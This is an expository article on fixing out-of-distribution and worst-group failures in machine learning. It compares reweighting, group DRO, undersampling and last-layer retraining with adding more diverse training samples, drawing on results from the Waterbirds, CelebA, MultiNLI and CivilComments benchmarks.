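# Reweighting groups or adding more diverse training samples as remedies for out-of-distribution failures

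## Groups, distribution shift and the two remedies

A machine-learning model learns from a training set and is then used on new cases. When the new cases come in a different mix or are of a different kind, researchers call this distribution shift, and they call the resulting errors out-of-distribution failures. A model can score very well on average and still fail in this way. The two common remedies are to give rare kinds of training sample more weight and to add more varied samples, which a developer can collect, make by altering existing ones, or generate with another model. They address somewhat different faults, and much of the disagreement over them arises because people don't say which fault a given model has.

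In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The researchers trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on these pictures. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the network had classified every training photograph correctly.

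Each combination of bird and background is a group, meaning a subset of the data defined in advance, usually by a label and an attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, with 3,498 training photographs of landbirds on land, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. (The counts come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, whose table swaps "land" and "water".) The last two are minority groups, which have few training samples relative to the others. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but not in general. A rule that looks only at the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs.

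Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule. This method, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss over all training samples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Small groups have little effect on an average. If a group makes up 1.2% of the data, as waterbirds on land do, a model can get 40% of that group wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

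### Two kinds of shift

It helps to write the data as a mixture of groups, much as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, write it as a mixture of domains:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g r_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g t_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of samples within group $g$, $r_g$ is the group's share of the training data, and $t_g$ is its share of the test data. The formula assumes that $P_g$ is the same in training and testing. For example, waterbirds on land look the same in both, though their share of the data may differ.

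In subpopulation shift, the groups' shares differ between training and test data, but every group in the test data also occurs in training. In symbols, $t_g$ differs from $r_g$, and $r_g$ is above zero wherever $t_g$ is. Waterbirds is an example. In domain shift, the test samples come from sources with no training samples, so $r_g = 0$. A tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals faces domain shift when it is used in a new hospital. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*.

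The distinction between subpopulation shift and domain shift is less firm than the symbols suggest. Koh and colleagues point out that a test domain may appear in the training set at a very low frequency, a case that doesn't fit clearly into either category. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts attributes that never occur in training as one type of subpopulation shift, whereas under the definitions above, a group with no training samples belongs to domain shift.

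### Three ways to use the samples already there

Reweighting multiplies each sample's loss by a weight that depends on its group. The training objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g(i)}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w_g = \frac{t_g}{r_g}$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss, and $g(i)$ is the group of sample $i$. The weight is target share divided by training share. The reason for this choice is simple: in expectation each group contributes $r_g \times t_g / r_g = t_g$, so the weighted training loss equals the loss under the test mixture. Where $r_g$ is zero the weight does not exist, and reweighting has nothing to work on.

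If the target gives each of the four groups in Waterbirds an equal share, each of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 21.4, and each photograph of a landbird on land gets about 0.34. A developer can reach the same balance by drawing samples from the small groups more often, as Sagawa and colleagues did to train their weighted model. In a pass of 4,795 draws, each of the 56 photographs would then appear about 21 times.

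This requires a target mixture, and often nobody knows it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) asks for a model that does well under any mixture of the groups. The loss under a mixture is a weighted mean of the group losses, and a weighted mean can never exceed the largest number that goes into it. The worst possible mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group, and the objective is

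$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

with $n_g$ the number of training samples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the group that the sample came from.

Group DRO is thus a kind of reweighting in which the weights change during training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that fixed weights can achieve the same result when the loss and the set of candidate models are convex, so that every local minimum is also a global one. In that case, the group DRO solution is one of the models that minimize the loss under some fixed set of weights. This equivalence can fail for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. In a counterexample with just two data points, group DRO finds a model with a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any choice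 of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where suitable fixed weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving group DRO itself.

Undersampling, a cruder method, discards samples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains as usual on the rest. For Waterbirds, that leaves four groups of 56, or 224 of the 4,795 photographs. Idrissi and colleagues select the samples once, before training starts, so the model never trains on the discarded ones.

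Reweighting and group DRO change how much each existing sample counts, and undersampling discards some samples, so none of the three adds new ones. With any of them, the network learns about waterbirds on land from the same 56 photographs. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives different weights to samples within the same group, but it also relies on existing samples. Last-layer retraining belongs with these methods too. It keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final linear classifier, usually on group-balanced data.

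### The other remedy

Adding samples can mean photographing more waterbirds on land, or it can mean augmentation, which makes new training samples by altering, mixing or generating from existing ones. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses Waterbirds as a test. Its method trains a detector on 287 hand-labelled masks to separate the bird from the background, then swaps backgrounds across the full training set. Yao and colleagues instead blend pairs of samples, such as two images with the same label from different domains.

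Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, express both remedies in one formula. They describe each sample by its attributes (such as form and colour for an image of a shape) and assume that images with given attributes look alike in training and testing. Reweighting resamples the training set towards the target mix of attributes. Augmentation uses a generator, either learned or approximated by hand-made rules, to produce new images for any given attributes. The final training data contain a fraction $\alpha$ of synthetic samples and $1-\alpha$ of reweighted real ones, so $\alpha = 0$ is pure reweighting. When $\alpha$ is above zero, the result depends on how well the generator reproduces real images, because a poor one adds samples without adding the variation that the model lacked.

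### The four standard datasets

Much of the evidence on worst-group accuracy comes from four datasets. Waterbirds combines birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection with scenes from the Places collection. The land scenes are bamboo forest and broadleaf forest, and the water scenes are ocean and natural lake. The smallest training group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training samples.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, with gender as the attribute. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

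In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that are correlated with contradiction in this dataset. Sagawa and colleagues count 206,175 training pairs, of which 1,521 are in the smallest group, where the first sentence entails the second and the second contains a negation word.

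CivilComments consists of comments on online articles. Each comment has a toxicity label and eight attributes that record whether it mentions particular identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. A coarser version merges the eight attributes into one, which records whether the comment mentions any of these identities. The smallest group in this version is toxic comments that mention no identity, with 12,731 of the 269,038 training comments.

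The figure for CivilComments depends partly on how researchers define the groups. Koh and colleagues evaluate models on 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of identity and label, so a comment that mentions two identities falls into two groups. Yang and colleagues use a version with 148,304 training comments, and its smallest group has 1,003.

### Three failures that look alike

A low worst-group accuracy can have at least three causes, and the number alone does not tell them apart.

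The mildest problem is wrong proportions, where every group has plenty of samples that cover it well and only the groups' shares are off. The 12,731 toxic comments in CivilComments may be an example. They make up under 5% of the training set because there are roughly 256,000 other comments, but they are still a lot of text. Reweighting is the natural remedy, since its formula corrects exactly this error.

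Having too few samples in a group is a separate problem. The waterbird label covers 17 kinds of bird, from albatross to Pacific loon, so the 56 waterbirds on land average about three photographs per kind. The average loss on so few samples is a poor estimate of the loss on the group as a whole. A weight of 21.4 does not improve the estimate, because it multiplies the influence of accidental features in those photographs as well as typical ones. Sagawa and colleagues saw this effect in a group DRO model that they had kept from fitting its training data perfectly. Its accuracy on the smallest group dropped by 15.4 percentage points between training and testing, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that large networks trained with group weights fitted every minority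 sample but still had their highest test error on the smallest groups. The researchers describe this as memorising. Weights may also do harm. In simulations on synthetic data, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that a widely used reweighting method can shift errors onto the smaller group without the harm being visible in overall accuracy.

The easiest failure to overlook is a lack of within-group diversity, which is how much of a group's real variation its training samples cover, regardless of how many samples there are. Every land background in Waterbirds is a forest. A gull on a car park is also a waterbird on land, but it lies outside the support of the training data, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. Adding a thousand gulls in front of bamboo would fix the shortage of samples but would not cover car parks. The Waterbirds test set uses the same four kinds of scene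 as the training data, so even a perfect score on it would not measure how well a model handles car parks.

Balance does not guarantee diversity either. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog-breed images, contains spurious correlations that make a model perform worse on new data, even though the classes are perfectly balanced among the groups.

Whether a gap counts as missing variation or as a missing group depends on how the groups are defined. If "waterbirds on tarmac" were a group of its own, its training share would be zero and the gull would be a case of domain shift. The difference between having few samples and having none matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, even though Wiles and colleagues treat unseen attribute values as the extreme case of rare ones, which is reasonable for their purposes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives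 the example of a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, so no weighting of the samples can show a model a blue square.

The two remedies are also hard to compare fairly, because adding samples usually changes several things at once. If someone adds 500 new photographs of waterbirds on land, the group grows from 56 to 556, its share of the training set rises from 1.2% to 10.5%, and its variety probably increases too. Any of these changes could explain an improvement in worst-group accuracy. Reweighting changes only the groups' effective shares, so the cause of an improvement is easier to identify, though that doesn't make reweighting the better remedy.

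The two sides therefore disagree about how much of a model's failure on a group would remain if the proportions in the training set were already right. Advocates of reweighting argue that the existing minority samples contain the pattern the model should learn, but make up too small a share of the training set for the model to rely on it. Idrissi and colleagues even question the mantra "just collect more data", at least when the aim is worst-group accuracy. Advocates of more diverse samples argue that a few dozen photographs, or a few thousand narrow ones, cover too little of the group for any weighting to be enough.

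## The case that reweighting existing samples is enough

The theoretical case for reweighting starts from an identity that holds for any model and any loss. Suppose that training inputs have density $p_{\text{tr}}(x)$, that test inputs have density $p_{\text{te}}(x)$, and that the relation between input and label is the same in both. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Give each training sample the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{te}}(x)/p_{\text{tr}}(x)$, and write $\bar\ell(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input $x$. The expected weighted training loss is then

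$$\int p_{\text{tr}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{te}}(x)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx \;=\; \int p_{\text{te}}(x)\,\bar\ell(x)\,dx$$

The training density cancels, leaving the test loss. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) built on this identity for problems such as sample surveys, where the mix of observed cases differs from that of the whole population. The same cancellation works for the joint density of inputs and labels. The group weights $t_g/r_g$ are the case where the density ratio is constant within each group.

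The cancellation requires $p_{\text{tr}}(x) > 0$ wherever $p_{\text{te}}(x) > 0$, so the training support must cover the test support. If 10% of test cases lie where the training density is zero, the weighted loss covers only the other 90%, whatever the weights. The identity therefore gives the right objective for a change in group shares, but not for the gull on the car park, which lies outside the training support.

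A practical condition is that the variance stays bounded. The identity concerns an expectation, but a developer has only $n$ samples, and the weighted average over them has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[w\,\ell^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[\ell]\big)^2\Big)$$

The variance of the weights can be infinite even when the training and test supports match. If the training inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the test inputs follow one with the same mean and variance 2 or more, the weights grow so fast in the tails that $\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[w^2]$ diverges. With a fixed list of groups, no weight can exceed one divided by the smallest training share, so the variance is finite but may still be large. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight. For Waterbirds with equal target shares, the 4,795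 photographs have an effective sample size of 652 if the loss varies about equally in every group, while undersampling leaves 224 photographs.

Shimodaira also worked out when weights are unnecessary. A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and label. For such a model, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal under covariate shift. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why the best parameters don't change with the input distribution. At every input, the true parameters give the lowest expected log loss, because the excess loss of any other setting is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true parameters are therefore also best under any mix of inputs. Weights matter when the model is too simple. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on where the inputs lie.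 At moderate sample sizes, the best weights fall somewhere between the density ratio and no weights.

This qualification is a problem for weighting neural networks, since a large network can represent almost any relation. In Waterbirds the bird alone determines the label, so some network gets all four groups right, and weights don't change which network that is. The case for weights therefore has to rest on the sample being finite and the background being an easier rule to learn. Anyone making this empirical argument also has to account for the finding that weights can lose their effect in a network that fits every training sample.

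### Group DRO and its results

In the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, the running group weights $q_g$ sum to one, and each training step goes as follows.

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability, and draw a training sample from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that sample and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
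4. Update the model's parameters $\theta$ by gradient descent on the sample's loss, with the step scaled by $q_g$.

At a step size of 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. A group on which the model keeps failing quickly comes to dominate training, and its share of the weight stops growing once its loss falls. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that for convex losses, the error of their version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The training time for their version differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

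With standard training settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but it stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The networks had fitted almost every training sample, so every group's loss was close to zero and the group weights had almost no effect.

Strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, made the difference. One form is a penalty on large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 for a ResNet50 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds, and group DRO then reached 86.7% and 84.6%. Stopping training early also worked, with 88.3% on CelebA, 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. But regularisation alone is not a remedy. Under the same strong penalty, ordinary training dropped to 37.8% on CelebA and 21.3% on Waterbirds, because a model that can't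 fit all its data loses accuracy on the small groups first.

Those last figures are a poor baseline for group DRO because nobody would choose such settings for ordinary training. It is fairer to compare each method at the settings that work best for it on validation data, a separate set used to choose between models. Sagawa and colleagues did this, and also tested fixed weights set to the inverse of each group's share of the training data.

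| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO gains about 28, 41 and 11 points over ordinary training, in line with the paper's claimed 10 to 40 points. Average accuracy falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieve more than 85% of the gain. On MultiNLI, they do worse than no weights, apparently because they overemphasise the rarest group relative to the others.

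An adjustment for group size also contributed to the Waterbirds result. Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant they tune, because they expect small groups to lose more accuracy between training and testing. At $C = 2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27 and the largest group an extra 0.03. With the strong penalty in place, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment improved accuracy on a group with very few samples without any new photographs. A larger adjustment isn't always better, though, since at $C = 4$ the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

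### Simple balancing, and a model that discards 97% of its data

If the problem is mostly one of proportions, a crude correction should do nearly as well as an elaborate one. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on all four standard datasets. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times and chose the best one by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

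| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group undersampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On CelebA, undersampling keeps 1,387 images from each of the four groups, or 5,548 of 162,770, and discards about 97% of the training set. The resulting model reached 85.6% accuracy on its worst group, against 86.9% for group DRO and 79.7% for ordinary training on all the images. The gap between undersampling and group DRO is smaller than the run-to-run variation. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, undersampling is almost a point ahead of group DRO, and Idrissi and colleagues found it about seven times faster to train.

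Theory also supports discarding samples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing groups by discarding samples lowers the worst-group error of a linear classifier on certain heavy-tailed data. Minimax results, which bound what any method can achieve with the samples it has, favour undersampling for some problems.

Two features of these experiments limit what they can prove. The image networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so the CelebA model did not have to learn general visual features from only 5,548 faces. The baseline is also much stronger than the one in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, with 85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 63.7%. Part of the benefit credited to robust training seems to come from choosing settings on validation data with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues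 chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 for undersampling. Using group labels to choose settings requires no new training samples, which is consistent with the case for reweighting, but someone must label the groups.

MultiNLI is the exception. Undersampling keeps 9,126 of its 206,175 sentence pairs and reaches 68.9%, while group DRO keeps them all and reaches 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the spurious correlation in this dataset is mild. Only about 7% of the pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model can't get far by relying on such words and must learn a lot about what sentences mean. It learns most of this from the majority samples, so undersampling loses much of that learning to remove a fairly weak shortcut.

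They illustrate this with a sentence pair they admit to cherry-picking. In the first sentence, the narrator remembers who brought Cynthia her coffee, and in the second he has forgotten. The group DRO model correctly classified the pair as a contradiction and was sensitive to the word "remembering". The models trained with reweighting and undersampling classified it as neutral.

Majority samples can therefore help a minority group a lot when both need the same hard-to-learn skill. But the loss of data can't be the whole explanation, because group reweighting discards nothing in advance and still reached only 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues point out that their reweighted model stopped training early, which limited how many distinct majority samples it drew. Still, group DRO got its nine-point lead using the same 206,175 pairs. The exception is evidence against undersampling and fixed weights,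 but not evidence that the dataset needed new samples.

Idrissi and colleagues take the success of undersampling to suggest that either these tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data. If the tasks are too easy, all the results in the table are weak evidence about harder ones.

### Last-layer retraining

A network's final layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. A model that fails on waterbirds in forests might lack features for birds, or it might have them but give background features too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the problem is usually the weights in the final layer.

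Their most direct evidence comes from test photographs with the background replaced by plain grey. A network trained normally on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on its worst group in normal photographs and 93.7% in grey ones. When they removed every minority photograph from the training set, so that background and label matched perfectly, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on normal photographs but was 94.0% on grey ones. A network trained only on grey-background birds scored 95.5%. Both of the networks trained on normal photographs had therefore learned the bird features, even the one that had never trained on a waterbird in a forest.

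Kirichenko and colleagues train a network as usual, without reweighting samples or using group labels, and then retrain only its last layer. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small group-balanced set, with a penalty that drives the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are about as good as group DRO's, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO reaches 77.7%.

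The balanced set can be small. On MultiNLI, the rarest group has 613 pairs in the validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues keep all of these and draw the same number from each of the other five groups. The resulting 3,678 pairs are less than 2% of the size of the training set. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the coefficients.

A set of this size is enough to choose among features the network has already learned, but it is too small to learn them from. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch on the balanced validation data for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

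*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov et al., 2022) also supports the claim about features. It compares networks from different training methods by retraining their last layers, and finds that the features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from group DRO. If that is right, reweighting only when retraining the last layer can achieve most of what group DRO achieves by reweighting throughout training.

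Kirichenko and colleagues documented some of the claim's limits themselves. They trained networks from random starting values on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half, but the digit predicted it too. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new final layer could predict the label from the harder picture almost perfectly. When the digit always agreed and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or a truck, this failed.

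A control experiment further weakens the evidence from perfect agreement. The researchers trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new final layer to full images. This network reached 92.1% on clothing pictures, about the same as the network trained on both halves. Features that happen to transfer can therefore be mistaken for features the network learned for the task. The claim still holds at 95% and 99% agreement, where the networks trained on both halves did better than this control.

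A bigger doubt is that the features needed for Waterbirds come largely from ImageNet, a very large and varied set of other photographs, rather than from ordinary training on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining reached 88.7% on the worst Waterbirds group with ImageNet features and no training of the earlier layers on Waterbirds, but only 53.9% without ImageNet pretraining. CelebA better supports the case for reweighting, because the method reached 85.0% there without pretraining, using CelebA's own 162,770 images.

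Retraining the last layer also can't add features that the earlier layers don't compute. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people classify by shape. A standard network went by shape in 21.4% of images where shape and texture conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on ImageNet images with the textures removed, which raised the figure to 34.0%. A whole network trained on those images reached 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

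### Whether held-out data counts as new samples

Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new final layer on validation data, which the network did not train on, so strictly speaking they added training samples. For the rarest MultiNLI group, the validation set adds 613 pairs to the 1,521 in the training set, an increase of 40%. An advocate of more data could reasonably argue that the method works because it adds minority samples.

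Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether existing samples are enough by refitting the final layer on a balanced part of the original training set instead of on validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% with validation data. On each dataset, refitting without extra samples achieved more than four fifths of the gain over ordinary training that validation data provided.

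The remaining 2.7 and 7.6 points might come from the larger number of samples, or from the network not having already memorised them. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) give evidence for the second explanation in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. On Waterbirds, they set aside 30% of the training set, trained the earlier layers on the rest, and then refitted the final layer on the held-out 30% with group DRO. In a plot of the network's features, minority photographs looked better separated from the majority when the network had not trained on them. After experiments with and without separate splits, they called using separate splits crucial.

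Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, also reserve 20% of the training set, and they fit the model without group labels. They weight each reserved sample in proportion to $\exp(-\gamma \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights differ. They also correct for class size. The first model does badly on minority groups, so those groups automatically get more weight. On Waterbirds at $\gamma = 4.4$, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is not far from equal.

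A developer who reserves part of an existing training set for these methods adds no samples, so the methods count as reweighting. Fitting on validation data adds samples, but they come from the same groups and, in Waterbirds, the same kinds of scene. This makes a group larger but adds little diversity within it.

### Weights for individual samples

Group weights treat all samples in a group alike, though some are mislabelled and others are near-copies of each other. More recent methods choose a separate weight for each sample. In *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) treat this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on the weighted samples, and the outer one is to adjust the weights to improve a measure of robustness on validation data. They argue that searching over weights is less likely to overfit than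 searching over parameters because there are far fewer weights to choose. With one weight per sample, the standard image dataset CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 for its training set, while a small modern network has 11.4 million parameters. Weights they learned with a ResNet-18 also worked for the larger ResNet-50.

The difficulty is to work out how a small change in one sample's weight would alter the trained model. Tracing the effect back through all of training costs too much, so Zhou and colleagues use only the last training step. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* replaces this shortcut with an exact formula, which last-layer retraining makes affordable. The effect of sample $i$'s weight on the loss of a target group is

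$$\frac{dL_{\text{target}}}{dw_i} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where the gradients are with respect to the final layer's coefficients and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Statisticians call this quantity an influence function. If it is negative, giving the sample more weight would lower the target group's loss. The matrix $H$ accounts for the curvature of the loss, which the last-step shortcut ignores. For a whole network $H$ would be enormous and might have no inverse, but for a final layer with a penalty on large coefficients it is small and always invertible.

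The method first trains a network on one part of the training data without weighting the samples. It then repeats three steps on the rest: it fits the final layer with the current sample weights, computes each sample's influence on each group in a small group-labelled set, and shifts the weights to help the groups with high error. The group-labelled samples are used to adjust the weights, not to train the final layer. The method reportedly improves worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 point over the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. This gain is modest, but the method also outperformed some that need more labels.

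*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in methods that give extra weight to samples with high loss. A waterbird in a forest has high loss because it breaks the usual link between bird and background, but a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird also has high loss. A method such as Qiu and colleagues' would upweight both.

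Jo and colleagues avoid using the loss. They build a reference distribution from a small validation set with clean labels, and give minority groups most of its mass. They then compute the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto this reference, where the cost of moving one sample to another is the squared distance between their features. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution assigns each training sample a number $f_i$, roughly the change in total cost if that sample had slightly more mass. A low $f_i$ means that the sample resembles the reference, and the weights follow directly:

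$$w_i \propto w_i^0 \exp(-f_i/\tau)$$

Here $w_i^0$ is a starting weight and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. At $\tau = 1$, a sample whose $f_i$ is lower by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight.

The method allows transport only between samples with the same label. Otherwise a waterbird on water could match a landbird on water because the backgrounds look alike, and an ordinary majority photograph would receive a large weight by mistake. Once the weights are fixed, the model needs only one run of weighted training. Jo and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, and a substantial lead over earlier methods when training labels are noisy, even if the errors are concentrated in the minority groups.

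Unlike group weights, both methods can give less weight to a mislabelled waterbird among the 56, or more weight to the majority photographs that are most useful to a minority group. Weighting individual photographs still increases variance, because a group of 56 with most of its weight on 20 photographs behaves like a smaller group. Both methods also learn which samples to favour from a validation set with group labels, so a kind of case missing from that set and the training data can't influence the weights.

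## The case that more diverse samples are needed

A weight can only multiply the loss of a sample that exists. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, 950 of horses in all sorts of places and 50 of donkeys, and that every donkey is on a beach. The finished model will also meet donkeys in snow and indoors. Whatever weights a developer chooses, the weighted training set is a distribution of the form

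$$\hat P_w = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} w_i\,\delta_{(x_i,\,y_i)}$$

where $\delta_{(x_i, y_i)}$ puts all its mass on one photograph and its label. Donkeys in snow have zero mass in this distribution, because no term in the sum shows one. Changing the weights doesn't add a term.

Two models can both get all 1,000 training photographs right even if one labels an animal a donkey whenever it has long ears and the other also requires sand. If they are equally confident on each photograph, their losses are the same under every set of weights, so reweighting can't make the training loss favour the first model. Group DRO has the same problem, since its objective also consists of losses on training samples. If the test donkeys are split evenly between beaches, snow and indoors, the first model recognises all of them and the second only a third. Which model a developer gets depends on other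 things, such as the network's architecture, its starting values and what it learned in pretraining.

Taken literally, this argument implies that a model would also fail on a new photograph of a donkey on one of the same beaches, since that photograph also has zero mass in $\hat P_w$. Yet the model will usually get it right, because a model that is right about one photograph tends to be right about similar ones. The argument therefore needs the further premise that snow differs enough from sand for this generalization to fail. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that premise.

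### Fifty photographs that count as six

Even on beaches, the 50 donkeys may tell a developer less than their number suggests. To balance the two groups, each horse gets a weight of 1 and each donkey a weight of 19. The effective sample size is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(950 + 50 \times 19)^2}{950 + 50 \times 19^2} = \frac{3{,}610{,}000}{19{,}000} = 190$$

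so the weighted loss is about as noisy as a plain average over 190 photographs. More horses would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of them, and weights that keep the groups balanced, the figure would only rise to 200, because half of the weighted loss would still come from the same 50 donkeys.

The figure of 190 also assumes that every photograph is an independent draw. Suppose instead that the donkeys come from five beaches, with ten photographs of each, and that a model's losses on two photographs of the same beach have a correlation of 0.8. Ten photographs of one beach then largely repeat each other. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of $m$ samples with correlation $\rho$, it is

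$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$$

With a design effect of 8.2, the 50 photographs count as about six independent ones, and the effective size of the whole weighted training set falls from 190 to about 24. If the correlation were only 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 50 photographs would count as 26.

Equal weights within the group don't help with this, and no other weights would do better, because the five beaches have the same number of photographs and are equally noisy. Taking more photographs of the same beaches would barely help either. With 1,000 photographs of each beach, the donkey photographs would count as 6.2 independent photographs instead of 6.1.

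Adding photographs from new beaches helps much more. One photograph from each of five new beaches would bring the total to about 7.3 with equal weights, or about 11 if each old photograph had one-eighth the weight of a new one. Weights can make good use of variety, but the new photographs have to supply it.

### From repeated samples to small disjuncts

An older form of this argument comes from research on class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than another. Earlier researchers had found that repeating samples with the rarer label did little to help classifiers recognize it. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, explained this in terms of decision regions, the parts of the input space where a classifier predicts a particular label.

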